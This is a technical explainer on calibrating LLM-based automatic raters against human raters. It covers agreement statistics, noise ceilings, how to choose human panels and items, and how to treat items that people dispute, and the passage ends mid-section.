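# Calibrating automatic raters against human raters: measuring agreement and choosing between graded scales and win, loss or tie judgements

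## What an automatic rater is and what calibrating it means

An automatic rater is a language model that judges the quality of text, usually text written by another language model. Researchers also call it an autorater, an LLM judge or an autograder. Some raters are general-purpose models working from a prompt, and others are trained further for the task. Developers use them in place of human raters to compare models, to give feedback to a model in training, and to label data. Calibrating an automatic rater means measuring how closely its judgements match those of human raters, and then improving the match.

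### Why people hand grading to a model

A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but nobody can write a key for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference text, so they mark down good responses that use different words. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a Google whitepaper (Sigler and Xue, 2025), points out that these measures often correlate only weakly with human judgement on complex, open-ended tasks.

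People can judge such responses, but they have to be paid. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their human raters $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. They compared six models on 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models make 15 pairs, so collecting one vote per pair on every question and follow-up takes 2,400 votes. A seventh model would add 960. A developer who changes a prompt every few days cannot buy that many votes each time.

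A model can make these judgements in an afternoon and write out its reasons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers justify automatic raters and finds that they repeatedly assume the models can act as proxies for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and cost less. Speed and price are easy to check, but it takes work to establish whether a model is a good proxy for human judgement.

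### One response, judged in three ways

One example from Zheng and colleagues is an arithmetic question about how much Benjamin spends when he buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One response says $295, but the right answer is $280.

Pointwise scoring means judging one response alone and giving it a score on a fixed scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, a strict rater would give the $295 response a 1, while a lenient one might give it a 2 for answering the question clearly. A rubric is a set of written criteria that tells raters what to look for and how to score it, and is meant to settle such cases. The tutorial slides by Li, Sigler and Xue (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models*, include a rubric for summaries. A summary gets 5 if it follows the instructions, sticks to its source, is concise and fluent, and matches a reference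 summary, and 1 if it strays from its source.

A rater can also score several dimensions, or aspects of quality. The guidelines for *HelpSteer* (2023), a set of rated responses from the chip company Nvidia, list five, each scored on a 5-point scale: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The $295 response might get 5 for coherence and 1 for each of the others. The low scores for complexity and verbosity are descriptions, not criticisms, since low verbosity just means that the response is concise, so an average of all five scores would be meaningless. Even "correctness" needs to be defined in detail, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds checkboxes to it for faults such as incorrect information, missing key information and unwarranted refusals.

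Pairwise judgement compares two responses to the same prompt, and the verdict is win, loss or, if the rules allow it, tie. In one example, the two responses to an arithmetic question are $295 and $115. Both are wrong, so a tie is defensible, though someone might prefer the closer answer. GPT-4, the rater, called the $295 response correct and gave it the win. It calculated the three subtotals correctly, as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295. It answered 280, the correct total, when given the same question without the responses.

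A verdict also doesn't show whether either response was any good, whereas a score of 1 would show that a response was poor. Scores can be converted into verdicts by giving the win to the higher score and treating equal scores as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4's scores out of 10, but a verdict alone can't be converted back into scores. However, they warn that scores may miss small differences between two responses and may shift when the rater model changes.

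Practitioners have rules of thumb for choosing a form of judgement. The overview *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends scoring single responses for fairly objective checks, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and comparing pairs for subjective qualities such as tone or persuasiveness. The central question in making this choice is how far the evidence supports that advice.

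### Three meanings of "calibration"

The word has at least three senses in this literature, and people slide between them.

Calibration most often means agreement with human judgements. Sigler and Xue use the word this way when they describe calibrating raters against people, with agreement rates for pairwise verdicts and correlations for scores. A rater calibrated in this sense tends to pick the responses that people pick, or to rank responses as people do.

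A second sense is placement, or where the scores fall on the scale. Suppose people score three responses 2, 3 and 4, and the rater scores them 3, 4 and 5. The rater puts the responses in the same order as people do but scores each one a point too high. This does not matter to someone who only wants the best of the three, but it matters a lot to a team that releases a product once its responses average 4, because the rater's average is 4 when people's is 3.

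The remaining sense comes from forecasting and applies to raters that state probabilities. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) write *p\**(*x*) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response B in the pair *x*. A rater that estimates this probability is calibrated if people prefer B 80% of the time among the pairs where it states 80%, and likewise for every other value. They use probabilities because a bare verdict doesn't show whether people are split 50/50 or 80/20. Developers can train raters to output such probabilities.

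A rater can be well calibrated without agreeing often with people, or the reverse. If the two responses appear in random order, a rater that assigns a 50% probability to each response in every pair is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose between them. A rater that always picks the majority's favourite with 100% confidence agrees with people as often as any rater could, but its probabilities are badly wrong.

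Agreement and placement are the main subject in what follows. They decide whether a rater's verdicts and scores can replace a person's.

### Reliability and validity

A rater is reliable if it gives the same answer when it judges an item again, or if another rater gives the same answer. It is valid if its answers measure the quality they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take these terms from measurement theory, a framework from the social sciences. Random error varies from one attempt to the next and makes a rater less reliable, while systematic error, or bias, shifts its answers in the same direction every time and makes it less valid.

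Random error can make an automatic rater give different verdicts on the same responses. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open models the same pairs of responses from MT-Bench three times, with the same prompt and settings. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, returned the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Error of this kind partly cancels out when several runs are combined. In a separate test, where the raters judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried switching off random sampling so that a model would always give the same output, but this made accuracy slightly worse than that of an average single run.

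A rater can be systematically biased even when its scores are consistent. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had an open model, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. It repeated its exact score on 97.3% of them. Its scores averaged 23 points above the mean of nine human annotators, and their correlation with the human scores was 0.275, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.967, so disagreement among them cannot explain the mismatch. Averaging more runs would not have helped, because averaging identical scores leaves the error unchanged. The model is old and small, so these figures reveal little about current raters, but they show that consistency alone is poor evidence of quality.

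A rater's verdicts can also be steady because it fails to notice changes that should affect them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven raters judge whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, before and after the claims were edited. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the correct verdict, for example by turning a claim about one river basin into a claim about all basins. With the raters' cut-offs set so that at least 90% of verdicts survived the stylistic edits, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of those edits and changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Most checks on raters test only whether verdicts stay the same when they should.

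For many qualities, such as helpfulness or tone, there is no right answer independent of what people think. Agreement with human ratings must then serve as evidence that an automatic rater is valid, and that evidence is only as good as the ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues trace how the use of SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries, changed over time. The original annotators saw five summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies of automatic raters showed the model one or two summaries, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes substituted their own definition of fluency. When a rater disagrees with the human scores under those conditions, it is hard to know whether the rater or the human scores measured fluency.

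### The 2023 result that made the practice common

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Their report is a large part of why automatic raters became widely used.

The experts were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast around 3,000 votes on MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and an inconsistent result counted as a tie. Agreement meant the chance that two raters picked at random would cast the same vote on a random question. For the first turn of each conversation the figures were these:

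| Who is compared | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| The majority of people and one person | 90% | 81% |
| Two raters voting at random | 50% | 33% |

The famous number belongs to the column without ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 and a person agreed on two votes in three.

The comparison with people also favours the model, for a reason Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A model that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so it scores two thirds, higher than the humans only because it voted with the majority. The majority row, which Zheng and colleagues treat as the ceiling, is a fairer comparison. GPT-4 fell short of it by 5 points without ties and by 15 with them.

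Agreement also depended on which models were compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better, so a test using only closely matched models would have shown lower agreement. Some of the agreement may also have had little to do with quality, since Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only the surface form of the responses reproduces 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

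None of this slowed adoption. Zheng and colleagues had suggested that the method could become a new standard, and it did. By August 2025, Chehbouni and colleagues pointed to thousands of related papers and argued that enthusiasm for the method had grown faster than the work of checking it.

The 2023 figure is out of date, because it describes an early GPT-4 judging chat responses from models such as Vicuna and LLaMA-13B. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the majority advantage by comparing each person with the median of the others. The result is a human baseline that measures how well one rater agrees with the rest, computed in the same way as for the model. The paper applies this method to 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, each scored by six people. On how well a message captured the change,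 the human baseline was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.54, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.47 and GPT-5.5 0.45.

These scores were for software tasks, and He and colleagues reused the prompts of earlier studies word for word, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Still, human-level agreement is not a settled property of strong models, because the 2023 result behind that claim does not carry over to every task.

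### The order of the work

A good result on one task is weak evidence that an automatic rater will do well on another, so each new use needs its own check. People first rate a calibration set, which is a set of items that the automatic rater will also judge. If their ratings are careless or their rubric is vague, every later measurement based on those ratings will be flawed too.

The next step is to choose a statistic to compare the two sets of ratings. It has to suit the kind of rating and should allow for agreement by chance, which the table above puts at 50% with two possible verdicts and 33% with three. A team can then compare forms of judgement on its own items to see whether scores, dimensions or plain verdicts bring the rater closest to people. It makes sense to improve the rater only after these steps, by rewriting the rubric, combining several models or training one on human ratings,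 because otherwise nobody could tell whether a change had helped. Some error will remain, so the last step is to estimate it from the human labels and correct the rater's results for it.

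## Collecting the human ratings

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) wanted an automatic rater for ChatInvent, an assistant that the drug company AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry first graded ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions on four dimensions, including completeness and relevancy. Five of the questions appeared twice so the team could check whether each researcher graded consistently. The researchers used the same descriptions of the dimensions as the automatic rater. Any team that builds a calibration set must also choose people, items, repeats and instructions, and the choice of people can matter more than all the others.

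### Who rates

In SummEval, a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, score them as well. Averaged over four dimensions, its scores correlated with the experts' mean at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers' mean at 0.04.

A weak model doesn't explain the gap, because the experts' own mean predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model did. Moving from the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times larger also raised the correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed near zero. Each crowdworker's scores correlated with the mean of the other four at about 0.62, so they weren't clicking at random. Their scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote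 the summary, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank systems. The cause is unknown, but the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, since the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) also found that experts and crowds differ in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Their raters scored 200 supportive conversations on 21 components of empathy. A model tended to agree with experts on the components where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67 across components). For crowdworkers the same correlation was 0.17.

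Neither result proves the experts right. If a summary is meant for ordinary readers, their opinion may be the one that matters. The panel should consist of people the product has to satisfy, and a report of human agreement should specify who they are.

### Which items, and how many

The items should come from the material that the automatic rater will grade, in about the same mix. Granqvist and colleagues deliberately included more of the complex questions, where they expected lower agreement. This helps to find faults, but the overall agreement is then measured on a harder set of questions than the full test set. Items used to improve the rater's prompt can't fairly test the improved prompt, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a separate set for tuning.

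In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) suggest using 50 to 100 items and at least three human raters. With only 30 items, a single changed verdict moves the agreement rate by more than three percentage points.

Most teams choose the items at random. With only ten or twenty, a random sample can easily be unrepresentative, and Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to reduce that risk. Their method has four steps:

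1. The automatic rater and several other models score every available item.
2. A program calculates the rater's average agreement with the other models over the whole set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the team can afford, and keeps the one where that agreement is closest to its value on the whole set.
4. People rate only the chosen subset.

Over 75 combinations of dataset, dimension and rater model, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated human agreement by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer annotations than random selection for the same accuracy. These are averages over many repetitions, but a team usually collects its ratings once. When errors were averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random selection 83.8% of the time, but in a single trial it did so only 53.8% of the time. Most of the benefit came with very few items, and at 50 items Metric Match beat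 random selection in only about half of single trials.

Metric Match assumes that a subset of items that is typical of how much models agree with each other is also typical of how much they agree with people. This could fail if the models share a fault that people don't have. The method is most useful when expert time is very expensive and the budget covers only a handful of items. A team that plans to correct its results statistically later should keep a random sample, because such corrections usually assume one.

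### Why noisy ratings cap the correlation

Even a perfect automatic rater would not correlate perfectly with human scores, because the human scores contain random error. Suppose that *T* is the average score an item would get from an unlimited number of similar people. The score it actually gets is *H* = *T* + *E*, where *E* is random error, unrelated both to *T* and to the automatic rater's score *J*. The reliability of the human score is the share of its variance that comes from *T*:

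*R* = var(*T*) / var(*H*)

Because *J* is unrelated to *E*, its covariance with *H* equals its covariance with *T*. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

corr(*J*, *H*) = corr(*J*, *T*) × √*R*

No correlation exceeds 1, so √*R* is the ceiling on corr(*J*, *H*). Dividing the observed corr(*J*, *H*) by √*R* gives an estimate of corr(*J*, *T*). Statisticians call this step the correction for attenuation.

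Averaging more people raises the ceiling. With *k* independent raters, the variance of the error falls to var(*E*)/*k*. If *r* is the reliability of one person's score, the reliability of the mean is

*R*ₖ = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) analysed the reviewers' scores for 8,655 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.327, and papers had 4.05 reviewers on average. The formula gives the mean score a reliability of (4.05 × 0.327) / (1 + 3.05 × 0.327) = 0.663, and the square root of that is 0.81. A program that output the true *T* of every paper would therefore correlate with the mean scores at only about 0.81. A program that correlated with them at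 0.57 would have a corrected correlation of 0.57 / 0.81 = 0.70.

The same formula shows what other numbers of reviewers would achieve:

| Reviewers per paper | Reliability of their mean | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 4.05 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The ceiling is much higher than the score a person would get, because a single person's rating has its own error. One reviewer's rating should correlate with the mean of the others at about the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For ICLR that is √(0.327 × 0.597), or 0.44, and Huang and Zhou measured 0.445. An automatic rater at 0.6 would therefore predict the panel better than a typical reviewer does but still be well below the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of scores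 for second-language speech, reports a wider gap. With 80 raters, the ceiling for fluency was 0.99, while one rater reached only 0.62.

The ceiling also depends on which items are rated. Huang and Zhou made a second sample of 232 papers, spread much more evenly from very bad to very good, and its ceiling was 0.951. These papers differed more in quality, so *T* accounted for more of the variance, even though reviewers were no more careful with them. A correlation of 0.6 on one sample therefore can't be compared directly with 0.6 on the other.

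The correction handles only random error. In Narayanan's data the crowdworkers' mean score for coherence had a reliability of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91, so correcting the model's correlation of 0.030 raises it to 0.033. That calculation can't reveal that the two panels were measuring different things. The correction also fails if people and the model make the same mistakes, for example if both give higher scores for length, because *J* is then related to *E*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the equivalent point about right-or-wrong labels. When fallible people supply the labels, a model's measured error rate is how often it disagrees with them. Recovering its true error rate requires knowing how often people err and assuming that their errors are independent of the model's.

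### More items or more raters per item

Suppose a team can collect 400 ratings, each as noisy as an ICLR review, and its automatic rater correlates with *T* at 0.7. It could collect one rating on each of 400 items or four on each of 100. Before correction, the expected correlation is 0.40 under the first plan and 0.57 under the second. After correction, both plans estimate the same 0.7, but the first is slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 0.07 compared with 0.08 (using the usual approximation for normally distributed scores). The correction requires the value of *r*, which nobody can estimate from single ratings, so some of the items need at least two raters.

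For ranking systems, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that studies that rated each document once gave consistently more stable results than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

Google Research's more recent advice sounds like the opposite. Korn and Welty (2026) argue in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their advice comes from simulations, which Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *Forest vs Tree*. The team fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. The simulator produced labels for simulated people, for a model A that matched them and for a model B with added distortion. The team looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to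 tell A from B reliably.

The best number of raters per item depended on the statistic. For accuracy against the majority label, the best design on four of the five datasets used one or two raters per item. For total variation, which compares the full spread of labels, the best designs used between 40 and 240 raters per item, with 250 to 1,000 ratings in all. So the advice to use more than ten raters applies mainly to teams that want to know how divided people are.

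Even then, those designs can cover too few items to justify trusting an automatic rater. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight items. Pandita and colleagues also simulated categories rather than graded scores, and they had no budget to test the designs on newly collected data. A reasonable compromise is to collect one or two ratings on most items and several on a random subset, which can be used to estimate reliability and see where people disagree.

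### Repeats and instructions

Having people rate some items more than once separates two kinds of disagreement. If someone scores the same item differently each time, their scores contain random error, but if each person is consistent and they still differ from one another, they are probably applying different standards.

Granqvist and colleagues found signs of both slips and different readings of the rubric. On the five repeated questions, people gave the same score 82% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.69. Five questions are too few to estimate consistency precisely, but enough to identify a careless rater. On one dimension, whether the assistant stayed within its intended scope, the number of answers a person marked "below target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30. Slips can't explain such a wide range, and Granqvist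 and colleagues attribute it to people reading the rubric differently.

Everyone should be given the same rubric, which should stay on screen throughout. People and the model should also see the same supporting material. If only the model sees a reference answer, a disagreement may just mean it had more information. People may still interpret the same rubric differently, so it is worth having them rate a few items and discuss them before the main collection begins.

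### Comparing the model with a held-out person

With several ratings per item, a team can calculate a human baseline by holding out each person in turn and comparing them with the rest. Calderon and colleagues turn this comparison into a pass-or-fail test for a model. For each person held out, they count the items on which the model matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and the items on which the person does at least as well as the model. They then use a significance test to determine whether the model beats that person, with a small allowance in the model's favour because it costs less. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from the GPT-4o generation passed with some prompt. Because of the allowance, a model can pass while being slightly worse than a person.

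### What pooled labels hide

If a team keeps only the median rating, it can't tell whether the raters agreed. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have a median of 3, and so do scores of 1, 3 and 5, even though two of the three raters in the second case would reject a 3.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can matter by grouping items by how much people agreed on them. In MNLI, one of its datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over the whole set, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet and the majority label, so the model seemed as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all the people agreed, however, alpha was 1.00 for people and 0.83 for the model. On the most disputed 16%, it was 0.04 for people and 0.37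 for the model. The model's apparent equality with people therefore came from items where people disagreed.

A program that chose labels at random reproduced the effect. When two people disagree on an item, a third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, because it matches either one of them or neither. If enough items are disputed, random labels can therefore appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other.

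Elangovan and colleagues had shown that the overall figure could mislead, but their comparison still scored the model against a pooled label and people against one another, which favours the model. He and colleagues repeated the sorting with a held-out person as the baseline. They used the automatic raters that had done best in three earlier studies of software tasks:

| Task | Items | People per item | Automatic rater |
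|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of commit messages for how well the message described the change, and to 21% for how well it explained the reason for the change. For about half of the messages, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

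On the disputed half of the messages for explaining the reason, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, compared with 0.40 between people. But a held-out person agreed with the median of the other five at 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.06, and this was not statistically significant. When He and colleagues used three people to decide which messages counted as disputed and the other three to calculate the baseline, the lead fell to 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 when compared with individual people, without any pooling.

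For code summaries, holding out one person was not enough to remove the model's advantage. On the summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 when rating whether the content was adequate. With only three people, holding one out leaves two, and their median is still noisy. So He and colleagues put a person in the model's place and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries. That person also appeared to beat the human baseline, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. In the same test, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Choosing summaries because two people disagree on them guarantees that almost anyone else will look good compared with those two.

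Selection also exaggerates the model's deficit on unanimous items, including in Elangovan and colleagues' results, because people agree perfectly on those items by definition. When He and colleagues used only the other five people's ratings to identify unanimous commit messages, the held-out person's agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining it. GPT-4 still did significantly worse than the held-out person. On code readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's deficit from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

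Across all items, every original rater scored below the human baseline, though not significantly so for readability. Newer models did not reliably close the gap. On explaining the reason for a change, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64, below the older GPT-4's 0.75 and the human baseline of 0.78. Two systems that combine several model judgements matched the human baseline on readability but fell well short of it on commit messages.

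He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives disputed items less weight. An item counts for more when people's scores are closer to one another than randomly drawn scores would be to them. On a 5-point scale with every score equally common, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 receive a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 receive 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 receive 0. A model gets 0 if it does no better than random scoring, and 1 if its ratings are as close to people's as theirs are to one another. The score is useful for ranking models, but it can't show whether a model handles disputed items well, because those items get little or no weight.

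These checks affect how many people a team should recruit. He and colleagues advise at least four raters per item for a useful held-out baseline. Using different people to sort the items and to provide the baseline took six. Only a random subset of the calibration set needs this many raters.

### When disagreement is error and when it is not

Elangovan and colleagues distinguish questions that usually have a right answer, such as whether one sentence follows from another, from questions that can have several defensible answers depending on the reader, such as how readable a text is. When raters disagree on the first kind, it is often because someone made a mistake or the sentence is ambiguous.

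Many rubrics fall between the two. In Kumar and colleagues' data, experts agreed well (weighted kappa 0.76) on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, which they could often tell from its questions. They agreed poorly (0.29) on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. A vague definition may cause such low agreement, and a better definition might fix it.

The people who disagreed can often tell whether the disagreement is an error, meaning that one of them missed a fact or misread the rubric. If it is, the team should correct the label, or have more people rate the item if the answer is still unclear. If the rubric caused the error, the team should rewrite it and have every affected item rated again. Deleting the disputed items would leave a calibration set of easy cases and make the automatic rater look better than it is.

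The discussion should focus on reasons, because people may otherwise just move towards one another's scores. Agreement among SummEval's experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, after they had seen the other scores. Some of that rise may come from corrected mistakes and some from conformity, and it's impossible to tell how much of each from the scores alone. Keeping the first-round ratings at least makes it possible to report how well the raters agreed independently.

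If informed people still disagree after they have understood the item and the rubric, no single label is correct. The team should keep every rating and compare the model with the full spread of opinion, since a model that gives a 4 when people are split between 2 and 4 has not necessarily made a mistake. He and colleagues recommend reporting such items separately and leaving them to human reviewers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using an automatic rater for most tasks where people don't agree substantially. One human reviewer can't settle a matter of taste either, so the team will need several.

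## Measuring agreement on scores

Once people and the automatic rater have scored the same items, the team needs to measure how well their scores match. The automatic rater can rank responses in the wrong order or give them scores that are too high or too low, and most of the common statistics respond strongly to one kind of error and weakly or not at all to the other. The same statistic can also give very different results depending on which responses the team compares.

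### What each statistic measures

Let *h* be the human score for an item and *j* the automatic rater's score, with a bar for an average. The Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*j* − *j̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*j* − *j̄*)²)

Pearson correlation measures how closely the automatic rater's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the human scores. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, and it falls as they scatter around the line. Adding 2 to every automatic score, or doubling them all, doesn't change the correlation, but a single item with extreme scores can shift it a lot.

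The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It stays at 1 even if a rater bunches its good scores near the top of the scale, as long as the order is right.

Kendall's tau compares items two at a time. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.6 means that they agree on the order of 80% of pairs. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) points out that tau gives a slight preference the same weight as a large one, so trivial differences between similar responses can lower it. Scores with many ties need a variant of tau, which the next section covers.

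None of these three statistics responds to a constant error of placement. Suppose a lenient rater scores every response two points too high on a 5-point scale:

| Response | Human score | Automatic rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

All three correlations are exactly 1, although no score is right. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between *j* and *h*, is 2 points. The signed bias, the average of *j* − *h*, is +2, the same size as the MAE because every score is too high. MAE can also mislead. If people give 4s and 5s in equal numbers, a rater that always outputs 4.5 has an MAE of only 0.5 but can't tell good responses from better ones.

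The intraclass correlation (ICC) combines ordering and placement in one number. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between items. It has several versions, and the one for absolute agreement between single raters suits this comparison. For two raters and *n* items, the formula that Unell and colleagues reproduce becomes

ICC = (*MS*ᵢ − *MS*ₑ) / (*MS*ᵢ + *MS*ₑ + (2/*n*)(*MS*ᵣ − *MS*ₑ))

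Here *MS*ᵢ measures variation between items, *MS*ᵣ the difference between the two raters' averages, and *MS*ₑ the remaining variation. In the table these are 2, 6 and 0, so the ICC is 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. Another version, which measures consistency, leaves out *MS*ᵣ and would give 1. If a paper reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether leniency counts as an error.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ. For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool. Both are 4 in the table, so alpha is 0, the level expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it is convenient when each person has rated only some of the items.

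### The level of comparison

A team can compare average scores for whole systems, scores for all responses together, or scores for responses to the same prompt. Here is an example with three prompts and two responses to each, scored out of 10:

| Prompt | Human scores | Automatic rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 9, 8 | 8, 9 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.94 over all six responses but −1 within each prompt, where the rater prefers the wrong response.

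Dilanni and Deutsch prove that a Pearson correlation doesn't change if the raw scores are replaced by the differences between every possible pair of responses. Six responses make 15 pairs. Multiplying the human difference by the rater's difference for each pair and adding up the products gives 287, the numerator of the correlation. The denominator is 305, so the correlation is 0.94. The 12 pairs that mix responses to different prompts contribute 290 to the numerator, while the three pairs that share a prompt contribute −3. The overall correlation therefore mostly shows that the rater gives higher scores on prompts that attracted good responses.

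The statistics for absolute agreement also miss the problem, because every score is within a point of the human one:

| Statistic | Two points too high | Every pair reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| MAE | 2 | 1 |
| Signed bias | +2 | 0 |

A milder form of this occurs in real data. Dilanni and Deutsch compared 26 automatic measures of translation quality on English-to-German translations. One measure used only the source sentence and another used only a reference translation, so each gave the same score to every translation of a given sentence. Their overall correlations with the human scores were still 0.26 and 0.25, higher than BLEU's 0.15, presumably because some sentences are harder to translate than others. Their correlation within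 sentences was zero. For chat responses, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts.

Measuring agreement within prompts by averaging a separate correlation for each prompt works badly when there are few responses per prompt. With two responses, each correlation can only be 1 or −1, and it is undefined if either rater gives both the same score. Even with a dozen responses, one trivial error among otherwise perfect translations becomes an extreme outlier. Dilanni and Deutsch instead take the score differences between responses to the same prompt, pool them across all prompts, and calculate one Pearson correlation. In the example above, this correlation is −1. When they added a random offset to all the scores for each sentence, which kept the order within sentences, the pooled correlation didn't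 change but the ordinary overall one fell. The pooled correlation is still sensitive to extreme scores, so a team should look for those first.

Correlations are usually higher when comparing systems than when comparing individual responses, because averaging over many prompts cancels much of the random error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and automatic ratings of traits in the models' responses. Over 300 individual responses, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When the study averaged the scores for each of the 25 models, agreement improved substantially, to 0.78 for guardedness. An automatic rater can therefore be good enough to rank models but still score individual responses poorly.

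However, averaging doesn't remove a bias towards a particular system, and it can't help if the human scores hardly differ between systems, as with SummEval's crowdworkers. Narayanan calculated that the system accounted for about 1% of the variance in their scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the dimension. For the largest model's scores, the average was 40%, compared with 27% for the experts, so the model separated the systems more sharply. Calculating this share takes a few lines of code, and a team that wants to rank systems should do it for its human ratings before using them to test a rater.

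### How the spread of quality changes a correlation

Suppose a rater's score is the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If *s* is the standard deviation of the human scores, the expected correlation is

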